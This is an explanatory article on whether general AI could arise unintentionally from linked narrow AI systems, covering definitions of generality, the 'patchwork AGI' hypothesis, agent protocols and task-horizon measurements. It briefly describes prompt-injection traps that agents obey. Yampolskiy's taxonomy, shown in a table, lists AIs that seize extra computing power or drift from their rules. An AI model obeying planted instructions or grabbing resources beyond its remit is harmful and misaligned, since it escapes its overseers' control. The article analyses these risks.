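# Unintended general AI: whether it could arise from many narrow systems, and how institutions shape the path

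## Narrow AI, general AI, and what counts as unintended

Unintended general AI is artificial intelligence that has the full range of human abilities but that nobody decided to build. Most writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) assumes that a company or government sets out to build it and eventually succeeds. But it could also emerge gradually, if banks, hospitals and software firms install specialised systems for their own reasons and later connect them, and the connected whole turns out to do far more than any of its parts. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) think that AGI may arrive in some such way, through societies of AI systems whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model. Such a network is also called patchwork AGI.

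Whether general AI could arise unintentionally from many narrow systems depends on how the terms are defined as well as on the machines themselves. Researchers use "general" in several incompatible ways, and "unintended" can mean at least four different things.

### Breadth and skill

A narrow AI system performs well on one task, or a small family of tasks, and is useless for others. A general AI system, whether single or composite, can perform any task humans can routinely perform. Both definitions concern the range of tasks, which is separate from how well the system does them, and much confusion comes from conflating the two. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict the next word), which were general but barely articulate.

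In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that later writers often return to, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) turn this contrast into a grid of performance and generality. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. "Emerging", the level below these, is roughly that of an unskilled person. Generality has only two values. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues count a system as AGI once it *can* do the tasks, so by their definition general ability could exist for some time before anyone put it to use.

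The grid doesn't specify which tasks a system must be tested on or what share of them it must pass. Morris and colleagues expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people also fail at many things. Researchers also disagree about which human standard to use. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the machine with one well-educated adult and explicitly excludes the combined know-how of a whole economy. Both standards suit a single model better than a network. A large enough network of specialists might do most of what an economy does and still fail at something ordinary adults can do, such as remembering last week's conversation.

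*Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a 2025 proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object to treating generality as either present or absent. They instead define five levels, based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. This scheme seems more natural for a network that grows one connection at a time, and it means there may be no particular day on which the network becomes general.

### A chess program, a language model and a company

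The chess program is easy to classify as narrow. Morris and colleagues classify Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, as Exceptional Narrow AI, and Stockfish, a modern chess engine, as Superhuman Narrow AI. A faster computer makes Stockfish better at chess but no closer to being able to draft a letter.

A language model is also first trained on one task, predicting the next word, yet users can ask it for a contract, a proof or a recipe. That makes it a general-purpose model, meaning a single trained model that people can use for many different tasks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, argues that mastering language is enough to make a model this open-ended, and that general AI therefore arrived years ago. Morris and colleagues, assessing ChatGPT and its rivals in September 2023, accepted that the models were broad but rated their skill lower, as Competent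 at short essays and simple code and Emerging at most other tasks.

The skill of AI systems has since grown greatly. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), they have proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. They have also written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many in a form that a computer can check. They have translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and have found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel and drafted the patches. But their skill is still uneven. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer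 to ordinary office work. *From AGI to ASI* describes current models as superhuman in many respects but still not general enough.

An imaginary insurance company has three hundred specialised tools. One reads claim forms, another estimates repair costs from photographs, another looks for fraud, and another controls the office heating. Each tool is narrow. As long as employees decide which tool to use and carry the results from one to the next, any generality belongs to the employees. Morris and colleagues call this kind of arrangement "General Non-AI", and their example is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace through which software sends small tasks to people.

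The verdict begins to change when software takes over passing results between systems. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps, using the result of each tool call to choose the next step. An agent at the insurer might request a missing photograph, wait for it, run the cost estimate and run it again if the figure looks implausible.

An orchestrator is the program or agent that splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. If asked to settle a claim, it would send the form to one tool and the photographs to another, then use their results to put together the decision.

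A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages or share an environment while they work. Some systems have an orchestrator that directs the other agents. In systems without one, the agents bargain with one another or edit the same files.

The insurer's software could then be counted as one system or three hundred. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing whole systems, including their built-in tools. They point out that outsiders often cannot separate a model from the software around it, and that the human brain has modules too. They concede that the same model then seems more or less intelligent depending on the tools and software around it, as a person might with and without a calculator. The effect can be large. On ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored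 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, takes the lower figure as nearer to a measure of the model and the higher one as a measure of a specially optimised system.

AGI Society, a researchers' association, cautions that abilities that appear across several AI systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them. For example, an internal OpenAI model produced the company's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. This caution is compatible with the earlier position. The insurer's three hundred tools count as one system if a task that enters at one point can reach whichever tools it needs without human help, and as separate systems if it cannot.

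Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) would still not call "vast assemblages of diverse calculators" intelligent. They argue that intelligence means doing more with less, by carrying a compact idea from one domain into another, as physicists did with the inverse square law. In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) replies that most human thinking would not meet this standard either. He cites a classic experiment in which people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also harm the tissue they passed through. The solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Participants had already read about a general who took a fortress by splitting up his army in the same way, but in one version only 3 of 15 found the solution without a hint. Experts do not do much better in unfamiliar situations. Neurologists diagnose heart cases poorly,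 and chess masters lose most of their memory advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Kilov concludes that if human competence is an "archipelago of experts", millions of specialised modules could also count as general intelligence.

His evidence shows that people transfer ideas badly, but it doesn't show that a person is a fixed stock of routines, because the neurologist who fails at heart cases can learn cardiology. Morris and colleagues require this ability when they include learning new skills among the general tasks. A system of three hundred tools, each covering one task, can't handle a new task unless some part of the system can build or train another tool. A composite system would have a good claim to be general if it could do this, and would otherwise be very broad narrow AI.

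### The objection that generality is incoherent

Some critics see a more basic problem in the notion of generality itself. Milton Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more formally that calling a machine's intelligence "human-level" requires an agreed distribution of tasks, an agreed way to add up the scores and a fixed budget of resources, and that none of these exists. Humans are not general in any formal sense either, since their competence reflects a narrow ecological and cultural range of tasks. "Human-level" is therefore a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition.

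*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) finds each of the popular definitions of AGI inconsistent or out of reach. It argues that no system with finite resources could perform directly at the level Morris and colleagues describe over so wide a range of tasks, and recommends measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more political worry, that the party claiming to have reached AGI usually picks the set of tasks used to judge generality and can enlarge or shrink it afterwards.

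One reply is to accept most of this but deny that it matters. *Physical AI* (2026) holds that generality is always relative to a stated scope, a performance standard and a resource budget. "Any task that humans can routinely perform" states a rough scope, and anyone who wants a firmer claim can add the standard and the budget. The comparison with humans is sociological, but that is not a serious problem, because the reasons for caring about general AI (who does the work, who can attack or defend a computer network) are social too. *Definitional alignment* itself acknowledges a similar pragmatic defence, that demanding further proof of generality starts to look like metaphysics once a system produces expert-grade work across a wide range of paid occupations.

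There is also a formal reply. Genewein and colleagues lean on a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, which scores an agent by its weighted average performance over all computable tasks:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments carry the most weight. The formula supplies the distribution of tasks that *The Relativity of AGI* finds missing, and it makes generality a continuum on which the human level has no special status. However, nobody can compute the sum, and the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. The formula therefore shows that the notion of generality is coherent, but it does not provide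 a way to measure a real system.

The objection weakens announcements that "AGI has arrived", which have no definite truth value without a stated scope and standard. It does much less to weaken the claim that a network's range of tasks could widen well past what anyone had planned, since that claim needs only a comparison between the list of planned tasks and a longer one. Critics of the goal sometimes add that experts do not want it. Tech Policy Press' *Most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent* reports a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 77% preferred to prioritise systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI. That preference bears on whether general AI is a wise aim, but an unwise aim can still be coherent.

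### Four senses of "unintended"

General AI might be *unaimed*, if it arises as a by-product of projects with other goals. It might be *unprepared*, if somebody aims at it but nobody plans for its effects. It might be *unnoticed*, if it exists but no one has recognised it. Or it might be *unowned*, if every part has an owner but no one is answerable for the whole.

In the strict sense, unintended emergence is the unaimed kind, in which general ability arrives without any person or organisation having decided to bring it about. The distinction matters because showing that laboratories are pursuing general AI on purpose answers only the claim that it would emerge unaimed. Four hard cases show how emergence can be unintended in one sense but not in another.

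| Case | Unaimed? | Unprepared? | Unnoticed? | Unowned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory that declares AGI as its goal | No | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| A model that turns out broader than its makers expected | In part | Probably | For a while | No |
| A firm that links its tools only to save money | Yes | Probably | Probably | No |
| A market in which no participant sees the whole | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |

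OpenAI openly aims to build AGI, which its charter defines as highly autonomous AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". According to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing and suggested that future observers might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. An organisation can evidently aim for AGI and still be unsure whether it has achieved it. According to 吴, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend into existing growth so smoothly that nobody will find the turning point even in hindsight.

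A model that surprises its developer is harder to classify. Morris and colleagues note that people often associate AGI with "emergent" properties, meaning capabilities that the developer did not explicitly anticipate. Suppose a developer wants a better programming assistant and gets a model that can also plan a laboratory experiment. The developer aimed for some breadth, but not this much or this kind. A workable test is whether the extra ability was among the reasons for training the model. If it was not, the developer did not aim for it, even though the project as a whole was deliberate and one company is clearly responsible for the result.

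The insurer connects its three hundred tools to save on salaries, and nobody there wants general AI. The managers may foresee that connecting the tools will produce wider abilities, and may even welcome them, but the saving remains their reason. Similarly, a driver knows that a journey will wear down the tyres but does not drive for that purpose. A sceptic might object that the managers were aiming at generality when they bought an orchestrator able to accept any request, because one flexible program costs less than three hundred rigid ones. The objection has some force, but it blurs foresight and intention. The managers would still be responsible for an unintended general AI, since the firm owns the tools and the links between them.

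The market is the purest case, but also the one where it is least clear that general AI has arrived. In such a market, many firms' agents would buy services from one another, and no participant could see more than its own contracts. All four senses could apply at once. But a human economy already performs every task that humans perform, and nobody calls it a general intelligence. The market of agents would count only if someone could submit an arbitrary task and have AI systems carry it through, with no people filling the gaps. Whether the market is unowned depends on law as much as on technology, since a legislature could make some participant liable for the whole even if the software stayed the same.

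### Weak emergence

Talk of general ability "emerging" from a market or a network can sound mystical. The relevant notion is a modest one. A property of a group is weakly emergent if it follows entirely from the parts and their interactions but is hard to foresee from knowledge of the parts. The philosopher Mark Bedau, who gave the term its standard definition in 1997, made "hard" more exact: one can derive the property only by simulating the system. (Strong emergence would be a property that does not follow from the parts even in principle. The case for unintended general AI has no need of it.)

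An ant colony finds short routes to food although no ant compares routes. Each ant lays a chemical trail as it walks and tends to follow the strongest trail it meets. Ants that happen to take the shorter path return sooner, so in the first minutes that path gets more trips and therefore more scent. The scent draws more ants, which lay more scent, until most ants take the short route. Each ant responds only to the trails it meets, and someone who studied a single ant would be unlikely to predict the result.

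The price system works on people in a comparable way. It coordinates knowledge that no single participant holds. Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin in 1945. If a source of tin fails, or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing which of the two happened.

Linked AI tools resemble the tin market more closely than the ant colony. Natural selection has tuned the ants' behaviour to the good of the colony, whereas buyers of tin look after themselves, and the same kind of local reaction that produces sensible prices also produces crashes. A weakly emergent property therefore need not be useful. It need not be general either. An ant colony can find the short route but cannot play chess. The fact that a group does something none of its members does is not by itself a reason to expect general ability, which would take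 a further argument about how many different parts there are and how freely they can combine.

A property can also be hard to foresee but still possible to discover. If simulation reveals the property, so does observing the actual network as it runs. A network's general ability would go unnoticed only if nobody was testing the network as a whole.

### Yampolskiy's pathways

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts AI systems by how and when they became dangerous. The columns of its table give the cause. Three causes are external: someone's purpose, someone's mistake, or the system's environment. The fourth, "independently", is internal and covers changes that originate in the system itself. The rows separate dangers that appear before deployment from those that appear after. The paper's examples fill the eight cells roughly as follows.

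| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Military robots, malicious software, sabotage by an insider | Design errors, goals that do not match human values | A complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A "seed" AI that improves itself and develops goals of its own |
| After deployment | Hacking, orders to do harm | Undetected bugs, misread commands, a question-answering tool that seizes extra computing power | A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory | A self-improving system that drifts from its rules, or safe AIs that become dangerous as a group |

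The table classifies how AI becomes dangerous, not how it becomes general. "On purpose" means that someone deliberately made the system dangerous. If a laboratory builds general AI in good faith but gets the system's goals wrong, the case belongs under "by mistake, before deployment". A model that turns out broader than its makers expected most likely belongs there too, if the extra breadth does harm. General AI that arises from linked systems falls mainly in the lower row, because the systems are linked after they are already in use.

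Which column it belongs in is less obvious. Yampolskiy mentions groups of AIs under "independently", yet he defines that column by self-modification, and people wire the insurer's network together. By his own definitions the insurer fits better under "by mistake", as a side effect of poor design, and the market of agents under "environment", since the change is in each agent's surroundings. Only a network whose agents recruit new members and rewrite their own connections would fit easily under "independently". He allows that most problems could appear in more than one category. These examples are hard to place because each cell describes what happened to *a system*, which presupposes that one can say where the system ends.

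Yampolskiy thought deliberate malice deserved the most attention, because a designer who means harm can include every other kind of fault on purpose. He devotes one sentence of his paper to the possibility that safe systems might become dangerous when combined, and the only reason he offers is that the whole is frequently greater than the sum of its parts.

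## The argument that general AI could arise without anyone deciding to build it

Yampolskiy's one reason applies equally to an ant colony, so a fuller argument has to explain why linked AI systems would gain breadth in particular, and why this could happen without anyone choosing it. People who take the possibility seriously differ in emphasis, but their arguments rest on roughly the same five premises.

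1. Companies build each narrow system because it pays by itself.
2. Linking such systems becomes cheap.
3. Linked systems can do tasks that no member can do alone.
4. The range of tasks that the network covers can therefore pass the threshold for general AI although nobody takes a decision at that level.
5. Safety work aimed at single systems then misses the result.

If the premises are true, general AI could arise without anyone aiming to build it. It doesn't follow that it will arise this way, since a laboratory might deliberately build it first. An objection could therefore show that general AI won't arise this way without showing that it couldn't.

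### From Minsky to Tomasik

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described in *The Society of Mind* (1986) how intelligence might arise from parts that are not themselves intelligent. He called these parts agents, but they are far simpler than today's AI agents. In one example, a child builds a tower of blocks. An agent named Builder only switches on the agents Begin, Add and End. Add switches on Find, Get and Put, and so on down to very simple processes. None of these agents has a concept of a tower, but together they build one. If Minsky was right, the human mind is an example of narrow parts producing general ability. But evolution shaped those parts together, inside one body and over a very long time, whereas no comparable process tunes the software that an insurer buys from dozens of suppliers.

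Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the idea to computer networks instead of brains. His 1993 paper on the "technological singularity" listed several routes to superhuman intelligence, including the possibility that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". He didn't explain how this would happen. The phrase also suggests a single moment and perhaps consciousness, but the argument doesn't depend on either.

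The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more careful in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. He expected such a system to do best on problems that split into parts which its members can solve in parallel and check separately. He also considered the objection to Vinge that engineers find machine intelligence hard to build even on purpose, so it is not credible that it would appear by accident. Bostrom answered that it need not arise by chance. Many people could deliberately improve a network over many years, each for a good local reason, until one more improvement made it intelligent without anyone having planned that result. This reasoning underlies the fourth premise and still seems to be its best defence.

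His examples of collective intelligence are mostly human groups, such as firms and scientific communities. This weakens the analogy, because the members of these groups are already general. A hospital is good evidence that general minds achieve more together, but it gives little evidence about whether narrow ones would become general together.

The essayist Brian Tomasik, in *Artificial general intelligence as a continuation of existing software and societal trends*, expects narrow AI to widen into general AI by many small steps, with no single point at which it changes in kind. He compares intelligence with an economy. Flight and nuclear weapons came from insights into fairly simple physics, so performance could jump. An economy has too many parts for that. Suppose it has 100 equally important components, and one of them grows by 10,000% in a year while the rest grow by 2%. The whole economy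 only doubles:

0.01 × 101 + 0.99 × 1.02 ≈ 2

Tomasik compares the result to an ordinary computer on a vast scale. Some programs do particular jobs, others (such as operating systems and firewalls) coordinate or monitor them, and the user has no idea what most of them do. General AI would be the gradual automation of both kinds of work, with no overall goal written down anywhere. He admits that neither side has a conclusive argument.

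The arithmetic works only if the components' contributions add up, so that no single one matters much. But many tasks require several skills at once and fail if one is missing. Adding one component can therefore allow a system to do many tasks for which it already had the other skills.

### The patchwork hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, December 2025) gives the fullest current version of this argument, which it calls the patchwork AGI hypothesis. General ability might first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of general intelligence but have complementary skills and tools. An agent that can't do a job passes it to one that can. If none can, the network splits the job up or restates it. AGI would then be less an entity than a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which people mainly coordinate and check the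 work.

One example is a financial report that none of the four agents involved could have produced alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses trends in the figures and the news. Agent A then writes the summary.

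Somebody deliberately set up agent A to produce financial reports, and it did. The example supports the premise that linked systems outperform their members, but it does not show whether general capability would follow. For that to happen, a great many such arrangements would have to share agents, so that B and C also served lawyers, journalists and tax inspectors, and the agents could meet new requests in combinations that no one had set up in advance.

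Tomašev and colleagues think that software has some advantages over people in this respect. Agents can exchange information very fast, and one coordinator can deal directly with every member, so the group needs fewer layers of management. Its members may also be copies of one underlying model, which reduces conflict among them. This last advantage is hard to reconcile with the rest of the hypothesis, because copies of one model tend to have the same weaknesses, and a patchwork needs members that can make up for each other's weaknesses.

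### Why anyone would buy a specialist

Tomašev and colleagues argue that the best general-purpose model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses settle for a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still be slightly cheaper. Demand therefore produces many specialised models, and engineers put their effort into routers that send each job to the right one.

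A critic could answer that a specialised model is cheap to run but not to build. Suppose the insurer from the previous section reads a million claim forms a year, at 5 pence each with a general-purpose model and 0.2 pence with a specialised one. The specialised model saves £48,000 a year, which may well pay for its development. For a letter that the firm writes a thousand times a year, the same price difference saves only £48, too little to justify building a specialised model. So the premise seems to hold for common tasks but not for rare ones, and human work includes a long list of rare tasks for which general-purpose models are the natural candidates.

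Many of the "sub-AGI" agents in the network that Tomašev and colleagues have in mind would not count as narrow in the sense of being useless for other tasks. Often the specialist is a general-purpose model inside scaffolding, the surrounding software that gives it instructions, tools and a fixed order of work. Scaffolding for tax returns makes the model better at tax returns and often worse at everything else. The specialisation is real, but an engineer can undo it in an afternoon by removing the scaffolding. The hypothesis could still hold for a network of such agents, but it would not quite be the claim that general AI could come from many narrow systems.

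### How agents find and use one another

An agent protocol is a shared technical standard that lets agents find and use tools or other agents. Before such standards, programmers had to write a separate connector for each pair of programs they wanted to link. If the insurer had ten applications and wanted each to reach all three hundred of its tools, it would need up to 3,000 connectors. With a protocol, each application and each tool needs only one adapter, for a total of 310. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that such standards may contribute as much to general capability as improvements in the agents themselves.

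The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects a model to tools and data. A small program called a server provides access to each resource, such as the claims database. The application that runs the model requests a list of tools from the server and passes it to the model. Each tool on the list has a name, a plain-language description and a formal specification of the inputs it accepts. When the model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, the application sends the call to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result to the model through the application. Because the model learns about the tools from the list, the insurer can add a tool that existing agents can use without being rebuilt.

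Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, lets one agent delegate jobs to another, whereas MCP lets an agent use tools. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its skills, its network address and how to log in. Another agent reads the card and sends a message describing a job. The receiving agent can answer immediately or open a task with an identifier and a status, such as working, waiting for more input, completed or failed. When the task is complete, it returns the result, such as a document or a table. It never has to reveal which model or tools it used.

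Neither protocol ensures that an agent has the skills listed on its card, so an agent that advertises expert tax advice may give bad advice. The premise that linking agents takes little effort is therefore easy to overstate. The insurer that lets an outside agent into its claims database still has to decide what the agent may read, how to check its work and who pays if it is wrong, because a message format doesn't settle these questions. Every connection also gives attackers a way in. Tomašev and colleagues describe traps in which someone plants instructions on a web page or in a shared database, and an agent that retrieves the text obeys them.

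They acknowledge that deploying agents could be costly. Electricity and information technology followed what economists call a productivity J-curve, in which firms first spend heavily on reorganising, and measured productivity dips before it rises. If agents remain costly to deploy, the network will stay sparse and general ability will come later, if at all. If standards bring the cost close to zero, they think "hyper-adoption" could follow, and the network might grow denser faster than anyone could build safeguards for it. Their own safety proposals would deliberately reintroduce some friction.

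### Coverage and reliability

A small calculation shows how much linking could add. Suppose that the work people routinely do consists of 1,000 tasks, and that there are 40 AI systems which cover 20 tasks each. Together they reach at most 800, and that only if no two systems overlap. If each system's tasks were a random draw from the thousand, they would reach about 554:

1,000 × (1 − 0.98^40) ≈ 554

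Real suppliers don't choose at random. Some look for gaps, but others crowd into whatever sells, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

Linking the systems doesn't change the 800 tasks they already cover. It adds one of the missing 200 only if that task breaks down into tasks the systems already cover. For example, "settle a storm claim" might break down into reading the form, checking the policy, estimating the damage and writing a letter. If 150 of the missing tasks break down this way, the network can cover 950. The other 50 need something that none of the systems has, so linking can't add them.

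In the talk *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, DeepMind researcher Bullard (2025) uses "coalitional skill games" to study the same problem. In these games, each agent has a set of skills, and a coalition can do a task if its members together have every skill the task requires. The model makes the condition for collective capability clear, but it also shows how much that condition leaves out, since agents who together have the required skills may still fail to hand work to one another reliably.

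Handovers matter because errors compound. If a task takes 20 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole chain succeeds 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A 95% success rate for the whole chain requires about 99.7% per step. Correcting errors along the way can raise the chain's success rate considerably. In the table's scenario, a checker reviews every step, never rejects correct work, and sends each error it catches back for one more attempt.

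| Reliability of each step | No checking | Checker catches half the errors | Checker catches every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 99.8% |

So a mediocre chain with a very good checker does better than a good chain with none. But the table also assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as any other, and measurements of real agents contradict this. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by the nonprofit METR, tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it reports that an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Repeating a step is useless when the agent always fails at it. Passing the step to an agent with different strengths might work, which is the best reason to want a varied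 network instead of many copies of one agent.

The objection is therefore correct that linking systems cannot create skills that no member has, but it doesn't refute the premise. Whether the premise holds depends on how much of human work can be divided cleanly into separate tasks and how much the members' failures differ, both of which vary from case to case. Experiments are needed to determine whether actual groups outperform single systems.

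### How long a task one agent can finish

Tomašev and colleagues cited most models' inability to complete software tasks longer than three hours as evidence that no single agent was close to general, but the three-hour figure is out of date.

It comes from METR's time-horizon measure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Task length here means how difficult a task is for people, not how long the AI takes.

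When the patchwork paper appeared, the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, already had a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes what happened next. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had so few very long test tasks left that by May it was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. In November, METR published new measurements based on much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly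 every 3.6 months.

METR's time horizon trend is more certain than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

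Performance at real work lags well behind performance on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The remaining gaps seem to be largely in judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

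So models' skills are still uneven, as Tomašev and colleagues said, but the gaps are now in different places. This weakens the hypothesis in one respect, because a network can make up for one member's weakness only when another member doesn't share it. If every leading model is poor at judging which research direction is worth a month's work, linking them produces a larger system with the same weakness. A specialist model could help only if somebody knew how to train one, and training works best where a computer can check the answer.

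The longer horizons help in another respect. METR chooses tasks that can't be trivially split, and would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The horizon therefore measures the kind of work that linking helps with least. Cotra observes that human work seems to become easier to divide as it gets longer. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failed test, and an eight-hour job divides badly, but teams split up month-long projects all the time. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage while others carried out the pieces, and the team could keep making progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might itself take two months. But it might work for a surprisingly large class of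 software projects, and in March 2026 Cotra thought it unclear how far such teams would get in the following months.

A team like that would consist of a few capable general-purpose models in different roles, which is very different from the patchwork paper's population of cheap specialists.

### Crossing the threshold

According to Tomašev and colleagues, general AI could emerge gradually, as the network accumulates skills, or suddenly, if somebody introduced an orchestrator that was much better at dividing up and assigning tasks.

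Gradualism is plausible for the skills but much less so for whatever coordinates them, because a better orchestrator could cause a leap. Suppose the existing orchestrator finds the right breakdown for only 30 of the 150 missing tasks that break down into covered ones, so the network does 830 of the thousand tasks. A new orchestrator that finds all 150 breakdowns would raise the total to 950 at once, although no member has learnt anything. Tomasik's economy couldn't leap this way because each component there contributes only its own share, whereas an orchestrator contributes to every task that needs more than one skill.

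A central orchestrator may not be necessary. If agents can look each other up in directories, each can borrow or buy the skills it lacks without any program containing a plan for the whole system. This is the market of agents described in the previous section, and nobody would have to approve the purchase of an orchestrator. By the arithmetic above, it would also be the least reliable arrangement unless the agents checked what they bought.

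People could fill the remaining gaps. Tomašev and colleagues concede that human help threatens to make the hypothesis trivial, since almost any system can do almost anything if a person does the hard part. They count a network as patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if it sets the objectives, coordinates the work and hires people only for narrow expert or physical jobs. An insurer's orchestrator that sends a roofer to photograph some tiles would be a small instance, but an employee who asks an agent to draft the letter to the roofer would not, because the employee is in charge. The weaker version isn't general AI by the stricter standard, on which a general AI performs the tasks itself, but it matters in practice because it could arrive well before a network that needed no people.

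The most serious objection to the fourth premise, which none of this addresses, is that someone will decide to build general AI before it can arise by accident. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, expected AGI within four years or even sooner and regarded today's agents as a "practice run" for it. A well-funded company with that aim is unlikely to be overtaken by forty suppliers of office software that produce general AI unintentionally. Tomašev and colleagues reply that deliberate projects at least give their developers a chance to build in safeguards, so the spontaneous route deserves more attention than it has had. That is a reason to prepare for the spontaneous route, but it doesn't show that this route is more likely.

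The record since December 2025 mostly favours the critics on how likely this is. The horizon of the best single agents has gone from a few hours to about a week, and laboratories produced that gain deliberately because they wanted broad ability. The last step could still be unintended. If single models remain weak in some areas but teams of them turn out to be strong, a firm that assembles such a team to save money could cross the threshold without trying to build general AI, even though the developers of the models were trying to.

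### Societies of agents

Two essays from 2026 drop the idea of a threshold. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that "human scale" is an unclear measure because human intelligence is already collective. In their account, every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit, not from better individual brains. Among primates, intelligence grew with group size. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy stored it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand their effect on the economy, but the system as a whole did something he could not. Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue this pattern, with eight billion people and eventually trillions of agents working in shifting combinations.

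The scribe is a good illustration of how a system can do more than its members understand. Like Bostrom's firms, he is a poor illustration of narrow parts becoming general, because he had general intelligence even though his job was narrow.

The essay by Evans and colleagues in *Science* also draws on an experiment with two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers found that these chains resembled conversations between different points of view, with questions and corrections. This pattern emerged even though training had rewarded the models only for accurate answers. When the researchers strengthened the pattern, they found that it accounted for part of the models' advantage on hard problems. Evans and colleagues call this internal debate a "society of thought" and conclude that robust reasoning is a social process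 even within one mind.

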